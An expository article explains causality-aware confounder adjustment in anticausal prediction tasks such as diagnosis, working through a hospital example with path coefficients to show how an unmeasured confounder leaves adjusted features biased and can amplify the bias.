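# Hidden confounders in anticausal prediction: why causally adjusted features stay biased

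## Anticausal prediction and the role of confounders

In an anticausal prediction task, a machine-learning model predicts a cause from measurements of its effects. Medical diagnosis is a standard example, since a diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it produces. Confounders, which are variables that influence both the disease and its symptoms, complicate this. For example, older patients may have worse disease and may also get out of breath more easily for unrelated reasons. A model trained on patient records then learns a mixture of the disease's effect on breathing and age's effect on both.

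Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, proposed subtracting the estimated influence of the confounders from the measurements before training. This requires measuring every confounder. Chaibub Neto warns in a supplement that if some are unmeasured, the predictions remain confounded and the data no longer determine the effect of the disease on the measurements.

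An example that extends one in a footnote of the same paper is enough to show the problem. A hospital wants to predict the severity of a lung disease, the response Y, from a breathlessness score, the feature X. It knows each patient's age, a measured confounder C, but does not know about a hidden confounder H, such as an inherited trait that worsens the disease and also directly makes people breathless. Age and the trait are unrelated in the population.

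### Predicting a cause from its effect

The distinction between causal and anticausal prediction comes from Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Causal prediction goes from cause to effect, as when a biologist predicts how a cell will splice a gene from the DNA sequence. Anticausal prediction goes from effect to cause. In their example, someone intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement that produces an image, and a classifier infers the intention from the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal, including recognising objects in pictures and inferring people's sentiments from their behaviour. Diagnosis from brain scans is also anticausal because, as Chaibub Neto (2020) points out in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding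 adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, the images capture symptoms of the disease.

The direction of causation matters for prediction even though correlation is symmetric. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how common each value of the cause is. For example, lung disease at a given stage causes the same breathlessness in a village clinic as in a specialist hospital. But the probability that a breathless patient has severe disease depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones are breathless. If one patient in ten is severe, a breathless patient has a 31% chance of being severe. If half the patients are severe, the chance is 80%.

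Schölkopf and colleagues drew a testable prediction from this asymmetry about semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data. In a causal task the extra inputs should be useless, because the distribution of a cause holds no information about the mechanism that acts on it. In an anticausal task they may help. Reanalysing published regression results, the researchers found that extra inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets they had classed as anticausal (p = 0.016) and made little difference on nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The first p-value is the smallest possible for their test with seven datasets, but the result depends on the researchers' own judgement of which datasets were causal and which were anticausal.

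This work is of little help with the hospital's problem. Schölkopf and colleagues restrict their theory to a cause and an effect with no unobserved confounders, and Kilbertus and colleagues also rule out confounding, for simplicity. In their experiments, Schölkopf and colleagues group datasets where a feature is an effect of the response with datasets where the two share an unobserved common cause. This is reasonable for their purpose, since unlabelled inputs could help in either case. But the hospital needs to know whether breathlessness tracks severity because the disease causes it or because the trait causes both.

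### Causal diagrams

Researchers keep the two apart by drawing causal diagrams. Each variable is a point, each direct influence is an arrow, and no sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The hospital's diagram has five arrows: C → Y, C → X, H → Y, H → X and Y → X. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the missing arrows matter more than the drawn ones. An arrow allows for a direct influence that may be small or nil, while a missing arrow rules one out. The hospital's diagram has no arrow from X to Y, which means breathlessness does not worsen the disease, and no arrow between C and H.

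A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) gives the rules for when a path creates a statistical association between its two ends, which depends on the variables in the middle. A path that can create an association is open, and one that cannot is closed, or blocked. An analyst can open or close a path by conditioning on a variable, which means comparing only cases with the same value of it or including it in a regression. To show a chain, the table adds a mediator M, a variable on a causal path from the response to the feature. For instance, the disease might keep patients from exercising, and poor fitness might then make them breathless.

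| Shape | Example | Without conditioning | After conditioning on the middle variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | Y → M → X | open | closed |
| Fork | Y ← C → X | open | closed |
| Collider | C → Y ← H | closed | open |

The first two rows are intuitive. Age makes breathlessness and severity rise together, and among patients of the same age that part of the association disappears. Conditioning on a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads meet, has a counterintuitive effect. Pearl illustrates it with two independent coins. Once a witness reports that at least one of them shows tails, the coins are no longer independent, because the second must show tails if the first shows heads but is still an even bet if the first shows tails. Conditioning on a variable downstream of the collider has a similar effect.

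Severity is a collider in the hospital's diagram because age and the trait both affect it. Age and the trait are unrelated in the population, but among patients with equally severe disease, the younger ones carry the trait more often, since age did less to make them ill. Holding severity fixed therefore links the measured confounder, age, to the hidden one, the trait. The causality-aware method does this in its first step, which regresses breathlessness on severity and age.

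Selection into a dataset can also introduce a collider. Chaibub Neto considers a selection variable, S, that marks whether a person is in the data. If older people and sicker people are both more likely to attend the clinic, S is a collider between C and Y, and every analysis of the clinic's records conditions on it. Age and severity will then usually be associated in the records even if age has no effect on the disease. The association will tend to be negative, with younger patients sicker on average, because young people mostly attend only when they are quite ill. Chaibub Neto therefore defines a confounder as a variable with an open path to the feature that does not pass through the response, and an open path to the response that does not pass through the feature. This definition includes common causes such as C and H, as well as variables that selection has connected to the response.

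Analysts use a diagram to find which variables they must condition on. Greenland and Pearl set out the standard test, the back-door criterion, but they use X for the cause and Y for the effect. For the effect of Y on X, a back-door path is a path from Y to X that begins with an arrow into Y from one of its causes. A set of variables meets the criterion if it contains nothing that Y influences and if conditioning on it blocks every back-door path.

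The hospital example has two such paths, Y ← C → X through age and Y ← H → X through the trait. Age and the trait together meet the criterion. Age alone closes only the first path, and the hospital did not record the trait, so no set of variables in its records is enough. The criterion excludes fitness because severity influences it, and conditioning on fitness would remove part of the effect under study. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Under further assumptions, an analyst can sometimes identify a causal effect in another way, for instance through mediators.

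### Path coefficients

Diagrams show where association comes from but not how much of it there is. For linear systems the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out the amounts in the 1920s, and Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, gives a modern account. First rescale every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each arrow then gets a path coefficient, the change in the variable at its head, in standard deviations, when the variable at its tail rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays fixed. For the hospital, without a mediator:

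Y = aC + hH + (error in Y)

X = bY + cC + kH + (error in X)

The errors are independent of each other and of C and H. To find the correlation between two variables, Wright's rule is to multiply the coefficients along each path that has no collider on it, and add up the products. Three such paths join severity and breathlessness:

Cov(X, Y) = b + ac + hk

Here b is the effect of the disease on breathlessness, ac is the association due to age, and hk is the association due to the trait. The last two are spurious in the sense that reducing severity with a treatment would not change breathlessness through them. Chaibub Neto uses the same decomposition for the case where the analyst has measured every confounder, and designs the method to leave only b.

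If the diagram includes fitness (M), with coefficient p for Y → M and q for M → X, the disease has a direct effect b on X, an indirect effect pq through fitness, and a total effect b + pq. The analyst chooses which of these a model should rely on. For example, a hospital that plans to put its patients through an exercise programme might not want predictions that depend on how unfit the disease has made them.

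### Identification and estimation

Collecting more of the same data does not resolve hidden confounding. Suppose the hospital records only severity and breathlessness, and finds a correlation of 0.5. The disease could account for all of it, with b = 0.5 and no effect from the trait. The trait could also account for all of it, with b = 0, h = 0.8 and k = 0.625, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the variables are normally distributed, both cases produce exactly the same distribution of data, yet a drug that cures the disease would relieve breathlessness only in the first case.

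Estimation is the problem of inferring a distribution from a finite sample, and larger samples reduce the error. With 100 patients, the hospital's correlation has a standard error of about 0.075, and with 10,000 it has one of about 0.0075. Identification is the prior problem of whether knowing the distribution perfectly would be enough to determine the quantity of interest. Pearl defines a quantity as identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution for the observed variables also give the same value for the quantity. The two worlds above have the same observed distribution but different values of b, so b is not identifiable, no matter how many patients are sampled.

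*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) makes the same point with two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait of an organism. One gene causes the trait and the other shares a cause with it, and only an experiment that switches the genes off reveals which is which. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) discusses the finding that European countries with more storks have more births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Observations of the two variables cannot separate these possibilities without assumptions from outside the data. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) presents diagrams as a way to determine whether the assumptions an analyst is willing to make are enough to identify a causal effect.

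### Two meanings of "causal feature" and of "biased"

Some writers use "causal feature" to mean an input that causes the response. Research on prediction across changing populations often looks for such inputs, in the hope that their relation to the response will hold in every population. Chaibub Neto notes that some of these methods do not carry over directly to anticausal tasks. In the hospital's records, the only causal feature in this sense is the confounder, age, not the breathlessness score.

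In the other sense, a causal feature is one that an analyst has rebuilt so that its association with the response comes only from the response's effect on it. The rebuilt score, X*, is still an effect of the disease, but if the method has worked, Cov(X*, Y) equals b (or whichever effect the analyst chose) instead of b + ac + hk. Hidden confounding threatens causal features of this kind, which are the ones discussed below.

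"Biased" is ambiguous in a similar way. A forecaster calls a prediction biased if it is wrong on average, for example if it puts severity two points too high. In causal work, the word usually refers to association that does not come from the chosen causal effect. Greenland and Pearl note that people use the term loosely, and they define an association as unbiased for an effect when the only open paths follow the arrows from cause to effect.

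A prediction can be biased in one sense but not the other. Suppose the hospital fits an ordinary regression of severity on the raw breathlessness score. Its errors average zero over patients like those in the training data, so its forecasts are unbiased, but its slope is b + ac + hk, and most of that may be due to age and the trait. Conversely, an unconfounded feature gives forecasts that are wrong on average if someone misreads the severity scale by two points.

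Chaibub Neto observes that when the confounder strengthens the association between feature and response, removing contamination may lower accuracy on data like the training data. Researchers often accept this loss because they expect the adjusted model to degrade less under dataset shift, when the patients it is used on differ from those it was trained on. There would be little reason to adjust if the population never changed and nobody cared why the model made a given prediction. Below, "biased" means contaminated, except in sentences explicitly about forecasts.

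## How a measured confounder is removed from the features

Suppose for now that age is the only thing that influences both severity and breathlessness, so the hospital has measured every confounder. Let the effect of age on severity be a = 0.6, the effect of age on breathlessness be c = 0.5, and the effect of severity on breathlessness be b = 0.4. For every variable to have variance 1, the errors must have variance 0.64 in severity (Y) and 0.35 in breathlessness (X). The correlation between severity and breathlessness is then 0.7, of which b = 0.4 comes from the effect of severity on breathlessness and ac = 0.3 comes from age.

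With fitness in the diagram as a mediator, Wright's rule gives a third part:

Cov(X, Y) = b + pq + ac

Chaibub Neto rewrites the features so that only a chosen part of this sum remains. The three-term formula is complete only if age has no effect on fitness, but Chaibub Neto's equations allow such an effect. If its coefficient is g, the path Y ← C → M → X adds a fourth term, agq, to the covariance, which the paper's formula omits. The omission does not harm the method, because the adjustments that isolate a causal effect remove agq along with ac.

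### The algorithm

The hospital needs training records of X, Y and C, plus X and C for each new patient. Without a mediator, the steps are:

1. In the training data, fit a least-squares regression of the feature on the response and the confounder, X = μ + bY + cC + W, where μ is a constant and W is the residual. If there are several features, do this for each one separately.
2. Rebuild the training feature without the confounder's term, X* = μ + bY + W. This equals X − cC.
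3. For each new patient, compute X* = X − cC, using the value of c from step 1.
4. Train a model to predict Y from X* in the training data, and feed it the new patients' X*.

With enough records, step 1 gives b = 0.4 and c = 0.5. Since the residual is unrelated to severity, Cov(X*, Y) = b = 0.4, which no longer includes the 0.3 that came from age.

A new patient who is one standard deviation older than average and has a breathlessness score of 1.2 has X* = 0.7. So does a new patient who is one standard deviation younger than average and scores 0.2. The model therefore predicts the same severity for both, while a model trained on raw scores would predict much greater severity for the older patient.

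The regression in step 1 has to include severity, even though the hospital wants to predict it. A regression on age alone would give a coefficient of c + ab = 0.74, because older patients are sicker and sicker patients are more breathless. Subtracting 0.74C would remove some of the disease's own effect. X* should still correlate with age. Its covariance with C is ab = 0.24, as expected for a symptom that age influences only by making people sicker.

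Chaibub Neto presents X* as a counterfactual, the score a patient would have had if age did not influence breathlessness. The calculation follows Pearl's three-step method: infer each patient's error term from the data, change the model, and recompute the variable with the same error term. Pearl changes the model by setting some variable to a fixed value, whereas Chaibub Neto deletes C from the equation for X and leaves the rest unchanged.

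If the analyst instead imagined a world in which everyone has the same age, age would no longer contribute to severity, and the variance of severity would fall from 1 to 1 − a² = 0.64. The covariance between severity and breathlessness would then be 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256, which is too small. Cutting the arrow from age to severity gives the same wrong answer. Chaibub Neto concludes that the imagined change works only if it leaves Y as it was.

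### Why new patients' features need adjusting too

Adjusting only the training data is not enough in an anticausal task. Some widely used methods do only this, including those that reweight or resample the training cases, and it keeps the model from learning the spurious association. But a new patient's breathlessness still contains the effect of age, and the model multiplies the whole score, including the part due to age, by its slope.

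For a linear model with slope β, when all variables have mean zero, the expected squared error among new patients is

Var(Y) + β²Var(X) − 2β Cov(X, Y)

where the variances and the covariance are those of the new patients. If the hospital leaves their features raw, then

Var(X) = b²Var(Y) + c²Var(C) + 2bc Cov(C, Y) + (error variance of X)

Cov(X, Y) = b Var(Y) + c Cov(C, Y)

Both depend on how age and severity covary in the new population, which selection into a dataset tends to change. If the hospital adjusts the new features, every term containing c disappears. The table shows the error in the running example when the model moves to clinics with the same variances but a different Cov(C, Y).

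| Adjustment | Cov(C, Y) = 0.6, as in training | Cov(C, Y) = 0 | Cov(C, Y) = −0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| Training features only | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Training and new features | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Guessing average severity for everyone would give an error of 1, so in the last clinic the first two models do worse than guessing. In this example, adjusting only the training features is slightly worse than doing nothing, because it gives the model a steeper slope (0.78 instead of 0.70) and then applies that slope to contaminated scores. When nothing shifts, full adjustment raises the error from 0.51 to 0.69 (first column).

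The adjusted model is stable only against changes that involve age. Its error still depends on the variance of severity, Var(Y). If that variance doubled, the error in the last row would rise from 0.69 to 1.16. Chaibub Neto points out that some such dependence is generally unavoidable, since Var(Y) is itself a term in the error.

The argument for adjusting new features applies to any learner, linear or not, and to any performance measure. A prediction is a function of the new features, so if those features depend on C, performance will in general depend on the joint distribution of C and Y.

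Chaibub Neto tested this in simulations with ten features, one confounder, and 1,000 cases in each training and test set. Each of the 1,000 replications used new random causal effects, which stayed the same in training and testing. The covariance between the confounder C and the response Y was 0.8 in training and went from 0.8 to −0.8 across nine test sets. In one experiment, Var(C) also rose from 1 to 3 across the test sets while Var(Y) stayed at 1. In the other, Var(Y) rose from 1 to 3 while Var(C) stayed fixed.

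The causality-aware method was compared with three other models. The first used no adjustment, the second was trained on data in which C had no effect on the features, and the third was trained on data meant to have no association between C and Y. The last two represent methods that adjust the training data perfectly but leave the test data unadjusted. When Var(Y) was fixed, the causality-aware model's error stayed the same across all nine test sets, while the other three models' errors changed. When Var(Y) increased, the causality-aware model's error also changed, but less than the others.

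These simulations are a good check on the algebra but weak evidence of how the method would perform in practice, because the data came from the same linear model that the method assumes, with its one confounder measured. The comparison may also have been unfair to the third competitor. The supplement describes that competitor's training data as free of any association between C and Y, but the procedure for generating the data, as written, reuses correlated error terms, which would leave some association.

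*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) makes a more direct comparison. It applies the causality-aware adjustment either to both the training and test features or to the training features alone. Adjusting both gave more stable predictions in a regression task and a classification task. In the classification task, it was also more stable than matching, which discards training cases until the confounder and the response are no longer associated.

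Methods that adjust only the training data are useful when the hospital knows how age and severity are related in the population where it will use the model, because it can then reweight its records to match. The causality-aware method is for the harder case where nobody knows what that population will look like.

### Keeping a different part of the association

A hospital that has also recorded fitness can choose which part of the association to keep. In the table, age may have an effect g on fitness.

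| Part kept | Adjusted feature | Cov(X*, Y) | Needs Y for new patients? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effect | X − (c + gq)C | b + pq | No |
| Direct effect | X − cC − qM | b | No |
| Indirect effect | X − bY − (c + gq)C | pq | Yes |
| Confounding only | X − bY − qM | ac | Yes |

The algorithm above gives the total effect because its regression leaves out fitness, so the estimated effect of the disease includes its effect through fitness. For the other three, the hospital adds fitness (M) to the regression in step 1. To keep only the direct effect, it subtracts the terms for age and fitness, which requires a fitness reading for each new patient but no knowledge of severity.

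The last two rows differ because the hospital has to remove the direct effect, which it can do only by subtracting bY, and Y is unknown for a new patient. Chaibub Neto builds the indirect version in two stages, first removing age from the mediator to get M* = M − gC and then forming X* = qM* + W. The hospital can complete the first stage without the severity score, but it needs the score to compute the residual W. Dropping W would make the feature computable, but the result would be a rescaled fitness reading with no breathlessness component.

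The indirect and confounding-only versions cannot make forecasts for new patients, but they are useful as diagnostics on records where severity is already known. In the running example, the confounding-only feature is 0.5C plus the error in X. A model trained on it has a prediction error of 0.85, compared with 1 for guessing the average, so age, acting through breathlessness, could by itself explain 15% of the variance in severity. The causal part alone explains 31%, so the two shares do not add up exactly to the 49% that the raw score explains. The confounding-only version also misses the path from age through fitness, so it understates the confounding if g and q are not zero.

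The method can adjust new, unlabeled cases only because the task is anticausal. If the features X caused the response Y, the corresponding adjustment would remove the confounder's effect from Y instead of X, which would require knowing Y for the new patients. Chaibub Neto notes that in causal tasks the approach can therefore measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from confounding but cannot produce stable predictions for a new population.

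### Many features that influence one another

Real datasets have many features, and some of them cause others. Breathless patients walk shorter distances, for instance, so a walking test (X₂) depends on the breathlessness score (X₁) as well as on the disease and on age:

X₁ = 0.4Y + 0.5C + U₁

X₂ = −0.1Y − 0.2C − 0.5X₁ + U₂

One might expect the hospital to need to know that X₁ affects X₂, and by how much. It does not, because it can substitute the first equation into the second:

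X₂ = −0.3Y − 0.45C + (U₂ − 0.5U₁)

The coefficient on severity is now −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.3, which combines the disease's direct effect on walking with its effect through breathlessness. The coefficient on age combines the same two routes. The link between the features now appears as a correlation between their error terms, which both contain U₁. When the hospital regresses X₂ on Y and C alone, it estimates these combined coefficients. Subtracting −0.45C then removes all of age's effect on walking except the part that comes from age making people sicker.

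Chaibub Neto shows that this rewriting, called a reparameterisation, is always possible in a linear model. If Θ is the matrix of effects among the features and U is the vector of their original errors, the new errors are (I − Θ)⁻¹U, and the same inverse matrix multiplies the effects of Y, C and M. The inverse always exists because a causal diagram has no loops, so one can order the features from causes to effects, which makes I − Θ a triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal. The same method works for causal links among the confounders and among the mediators.

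After the rewriting, "direct effect" means an effect that bypasses the mediators, though it may still pass through other features. In the example, the direct effect of the disease on walking distance is therefore −0.3, not −0.1. This does not harm the prediction of severity, because the effect starts at the disease whether or not it passes through other features.

This helps when a dataset has thousands of features and nobody could draw the diagram among them. An earlier method, counterfactual normalisation, needs the full diagram, though Chaibub Neto notes that it gives the same adjusted features in the simple case of the simulations. The hospital still has to sort its other variables correctly and not treat fitness as a confounder. Including something that breathlessness causes, such as a prescription for oxygen, would be a worse mistake, because the regression would then condition on an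 effect of X, and the coefficients on Y and C would no longer be causal effects.

### Comparison with residualisation

Researchers who predict from brain scans usually handle confounders more simply, by regressing each feature on the confounders alone and using what is left over as the new feature. This is called residualisation. In the running example, it means subtracting 0.74C instead of 0.5C. Chaibub Neto compares the two approaches in a 2021 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

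The first theorem gives the covariance of each adjusted feature with the response in large samples. With one measured confounder and no mediator, this covariance is b for the causality-aware feature and b(1 − a²) for the residualised one, which are 0.4 and 0.256 in the example. With several confounders, a² becomes the share of the variance of Y that the confounders jointly explain. Because that share is between 0 and 1, the causality-aware covariance is at least as large in absolute value as the residualised one for every feature, which is the second theorem.

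The covariance in a world where everyone has the same age, found above, is also 0.256. The two match because the residualised feature is b times the error in Y, plus the error in X, which follows from substituting the equation for Y into the one for X. The feature therefore responds only to the part of severity that age did not cause. If a patient's lungs are bad because of age, the disease still makes that patient breathless, but residualisation removes this effect as if it were contamination.

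Chaibub Neto then asks whether the weaker covariance means worse predictions, and proves that it does for models with one or two features when the training and test data come from the same population. For one feature, with σ² the error variance of X, the expected errors are

Causality-aware: 1 − b² / (σ² + b²)

Residualised: 1 − b²(1 − a²)² / (σ² + b²(1 − a²))

In the example these are 0.69 and 0.86. Chaibub Neto only conjectures that the result extends to larger numbers of features, because the algebra becomes complicated, but it does extend. Let S be the strength of the disease's signal in all the features together, relative to their noise (for one feature, S = b²/σ²), and let v be the share of the variance of Y that the confounders leave unexplained. A linear model can explain a share S/(1 + S) of the variance with causality-aware features and v²S/(1 + vS) with residualised features. The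 second share is never larger than the first, because v is at most 1.

Residualising the breathlessness score makes it uncorrelated with age overall but correlated with age among patients of equal severity. This is the pattern one would see if severity were a collider, with breathlessness and age as independent causes. Diagrams in which age causes the disease and the disease causes breathlessness would not normally produce it.

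Under dataset shift, the comparison between residualised and causality-aware features is less one-sided than the paper suggests. Chaibub Neto's formulas assume that the analyst re-estimates the age coefficient in the new population. In the running example, the residualised error is then 0.86 when Cov(C, Y) is 0.6 or −0.6, and 0.71 when it is 0, against a constant 0.69 for the causality-aware feature. But a clinic that sees patients one at a time would have to keep the training coefficient of 0.74. The residualised error then falls from 0.86 to 0.73 to 0.60 as the covariance falls from 0.6 to 0 to −0.6, ending below the causality-aware error. This happens because residualisation subtracts too much for age, and the excess happens to improve predictions where older patients are healthier. A shift in the other direction would increase the error.

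The covariance result holds even if the true relationships are not linear, because it is a fact about least-squares regressions. Chaibub Neto checked this in 1,000 simulated datasets per experiment, with two features, two confounders, and 10,000 cases each for training and testing. The true effects were linear in one experiment and depended on the squares of the variables in another. In every simulation, the causality-aware features gave errors no higher than the residualised ones. In two parallel classification experiments, their accuracy was always at least as high.

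However, incomplete adjustment can also lower the error. In the experiment with squared effects, the adjusted predictions often still depended on the confounders. Replacing the linear regressions with additive models, which fit a flexible curve for each variable, removed most of that dependence and raised the error. The linear version had a lower error partly because it was still using the confounders.

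### Features from a deep network

*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) applies the method to the features that a neural network has learned from images. Linear regression on the pixels themselves would not work, because the effect of a disease or an object on any one pixel is far from linear. The last layer of a standard classifier computes class probabilities from weighted sums of the previous layer's values, as logistic regression does. If the network is accurate, those values must therefore be related to the labels in a roughly linear way. The analyst trains the network as usual, extracts the values for every image, adjusts them with the algorithm above, and fits a logistic regression to the result.

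The test case was a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 formed one class and 5 to 9 the other. In the training data 98% of the images had the colour that went with their class, green for low digits and red for high ones. One test set had the same mix, and in five others the link between colour and class became progressively weaker or changed direction. (Strictly, colour is a mediator here, since the experimenter chose it according to the class. The subtraction is the same in either case.)

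Across 100 random recolourings, the unadjusted network got steadily worse as the shift grew, while accuracy with the causality-aware adjusted features stayed high. A third approach dropped common images and added rotated copies of rare ones until each combination of class and colour made up a quarter of the training data. It was more accurate than the unadjusted network, but under large shifts it lost much more accuracy than the adjusted one. When the test colours matched the training colours, the adjusted network was less accurate than the unadjusted one, as in the first column of the error table above.

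The argument about the last layer explains why the features should be linear in the labels, but it does not guarantee that the confounder affects them linearly. The experiment favours the method here because it has only two classes and two colours, so the only effect on the average feature values that a linear regression could miss is an interaction, where colour matters more for one class than for the other. Age or scanner type could be harder to subtract. The adjustment also cannot add information that the network has not learned, so if a network had learned only colour, subtracting colour would leave noise.

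### What the method assumes

As usual in regression, the training set needs more records than there are variables on the right-hand side, and those variables must not be near-copies of one another. Their effects must be linear and additive, or only additive if the analyst uses the more flexible curves. The errors do not have to be normally distributed. This step can handle a very large number of features because each feature has its own regression.

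The confounders must also be recorded for each new patient. Chaibub Neto and colleagues think this is realistic in diagnosis because clinics already record likely confounders such as age and sex. This requirement would rule out uses where the model receives only an image or a sensor reading.

A stronger requirement is that severity and age must produce breathlessness in the same way in the new population as in the training data, with the same b, the same c and the same spread of errors. Chaibub Neto argues that this usually holds for demographic confounders, since it fails only if patients in the two places differ physiologically. That seems too optimistic for measured data. A different questionnaire or scanner would change c even if the patients were the same, and the hospital would then subtract the wrong amount.

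The most demanding assumption is that the analyst has measured every confounder. Violations of the other assumptions leave some trace, such as a curved scatterplot or a regression that gives different coefficients at a second site, but a missing confounder may leave none. The regression in step 1 can have small standard errors and residuals with no visible pattern even when c is not the effect of age on breathlessness. This happens in the hospital example once the inherited trait is put back in the diagram.

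## How a hidden confounder biases the adjusted features

The example now includes the inherited trait again, with an effect of h = 0.5 on severity and k = 0.3 on breathlessness. Age and the disease keep their earlier effects (a = 0.6, c = 0.5, b = 0.4), and the error variances become 0.39 for severity and 0.14 for breathlessness, so that every variable still has variance 1. The correlation between severity and breathlessness is now 0.85. The disease contributes 0.4, which is what a perfect adjustment would leave, while age contributes 0.3 and the trait 0.15.

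Chaibub Neto does not calculate how much confounding remains in this situation. Pearl (2010), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, did the algebra for a medical treatment and its outcome. The same algebra applies if we replace the treatment with severity and the outcome with breathlessness.

### The regression without the trait

The true equation for breathlessness is

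X = bY + cC + kH + (error in X)

The hospital has no H, so it regresses X on Y and C alone. The coefficients on Y and C then pick up the effect of H to the extent that Y and C predict it. To find out how much that is, write the best linear prediction of the trait from the other two variables, with a remainder r that is uncorrelated with both:

H = βY + αC + r

Now take the covariance of each side with C, and then with Y. Age and the trait are independent, so Cov(H, C) = 0. The other covariances are Cov(C, Y) = a and Cov(H, Y) = h. This gives two equations:

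0 = βa + α

h = β + αa

The solution is β = h/(1 − a²) and α = −ah/(1 − a²), or 0.78 and −0.47 in the example. Among patients of the same age, those one standard deviation sicker have on average 0.78 standard deviations more of the trait. Among equally sick patients, those one standard deviation older have on average 0.47 standard deviations less of it, which is the collider effect described earlier.

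Substituting the prediction of H into the equation for X gives

X = [b + kh/(1 − a²)]Y + [c − akh/(1 − a²)]C + (kr + error in X)

The last term is uncorrelated with Y and C, so with enough records the regression returns the bracketed coefficients. In the example they are 0.634 for severity, where the true effect is 0.4, and 0.359 for age, where the true effect is 0.5. Both errors contain the product kh, so a hidden trait biases the coefficients only if it affects the disease and also affects breathing directly.

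### What the adjusted feature still contains

The algorithm subtracts the estimated age term, so X* = X − 0.359C instead of X − 0.5C. In terms of the true causes,

X* = bY + kH + [akh/(1 − a²)]C + (error in X)

The adjusted feature X* still contains the trait in full, because nobody subtracted it. X* also contains a remnant of age, with a coefficient of 0.141, even though the hospital measured age perfectly and adjusted for it. The trait adds 0.15 to the covariance with severity and the remnant of age adds 0.084, so Cov(X*, Y) is 0.634 instead of 0.4.

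The remaining age effect changes individual patients' adjusted scores. With age as the only confounder, a patient one standard deviation older than average who scored 1.2 and a patient one standard deviation younger who scored 0.2 both had an adjusted score of 0.7. With the hidden confounder, the older patient gets 0.84 and the younger one 0.56. A model trained on these scores would again rate the older patient as sicker, for a reason unrelated to the disease.

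The remnant can also have the opposite sign. Suppose the trait worsens the disease but dulls the sensation of breathlessness, so that k = −0.5 and the error variance of X becomes 0.30. The regression then overestimates the effect of age, at 0.734, so the hospital subtracts too much. The table shows this case and some others. The true effect of the disease is 0.40 in every case.

| k | Estimated effect of age (true value 0.5) | Cov(X, Y), unadjusted | Cov(X*, Y), adjusted |
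| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.359 | 0.85 | 0.634 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.70 | 0.400 |
| −0.2 | 0.594 | 0.60 | 0.244 |
| −0.5 | 0.734 | 0.45 | 0.009 |
| −0.6 | 0.781 | 0.40 | −0.069 |

With k = −0.5, the raw covariance is off by only 0.05, because the contributions of age (+0.30) and the trait (−0.25) nearly cancel. Adjusting for age removes only the age contribution, which leaves the adjusted feature with almost no association with the disease. With k = −0.6, the two contributions cancel exactly, so the raw covariance happens to be correct, but the adjusted covariance has the wrong sign.

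Biases can cancel in this way even when effects are not linear. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) gives an example with two independent yes/no covariates and a treatment that has no effect. The crude comparison of treated and untreated people correctly shows no effect. Adjusting for either covariate alone introduces a positive bias, and adjusting for both removes it.

### Bias amplification

The trait contributes kh = 0.15 to the raw covariance. After adjustment for age, it contributes 0.15/0.64 = 0.234 to the bias, so adjusting for one confounder multiplies the bias from the other by 1/(1 − a²) = 1.56. Pearl credits the discovery of this effect, called bias amplification, to the economists Bhattacharya and Vogt and, independently, to Wooldridge.

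The harm from adjustment is easiest to see when age has no direct effect on breathlessness (c = 0). Age is then an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects breathlessness only by making people sicker and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. The unadjusted bias is kh and the adjusted bias is kh/(1 − a²), so in a linear model adjustment can only increase the bias. Adjustment also makes the score depend directly on age. The regression gives age a coefficient of −0.141, so when the hospital subtracts age's estimated effect, it adds 0.141 times age to the score.

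Pearl explains the effect with an example in which severity is the sum of an age part and a trait part, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. On average, the trait part is 0.25 higher in patients with a severity of 0.5 than in patients with a severity of 0, and age accounts for the other half of the difference. But among patients with the same age part, the trait accounts for the whole difference of 0.5.

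In the running example, age accounts for 36% of the variance of severity, the trait for 25% and other causes for 39%. Among people of the same age, the trait accounts for 25/64, or 39%, of the remaining variance. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, describe this as a growing imbalance in the hidden confounder. When we adjust for age, the average difference in the trait between patients one standard deviation apart in severity rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, compare the unadjusted analysis to a randomised experiment. Variation from an instrument is unrelated to the hidden confounder, like the result of a coin toss, and adjusting for the instrument removes that variation.

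Researchers often choose variables to adjust for by how well they predict the treatment, and Pearl quotes a tutorial and a medical-journal article that recommend doing so. Pearl instead advises preferring variables with strong effects on the outcome. For the hospital, a confounder with a large effect on breathlessness is good to adjust for, while one that mostly drives severity is risky if a hidden confounder remains. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* points out that telling the two apart is hard in practice because it requires knowing the causes, not just the correlations.

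### When adjusting is worse than doing nothing

Age is a real confounder in the running example, so adjusting for it has a benefit (removing ac = 0.30) as well as a cost (amplifying kh). When both biases are positive, Pearl's condition for the benefit to win is

c/a ≥ kh/(1 − a²)

With a = 0.6 and kh = 0.15, this requires c to be at least 0.141. Since c is 0.5, adjustment reduces the error from 0.45 to 0.234.

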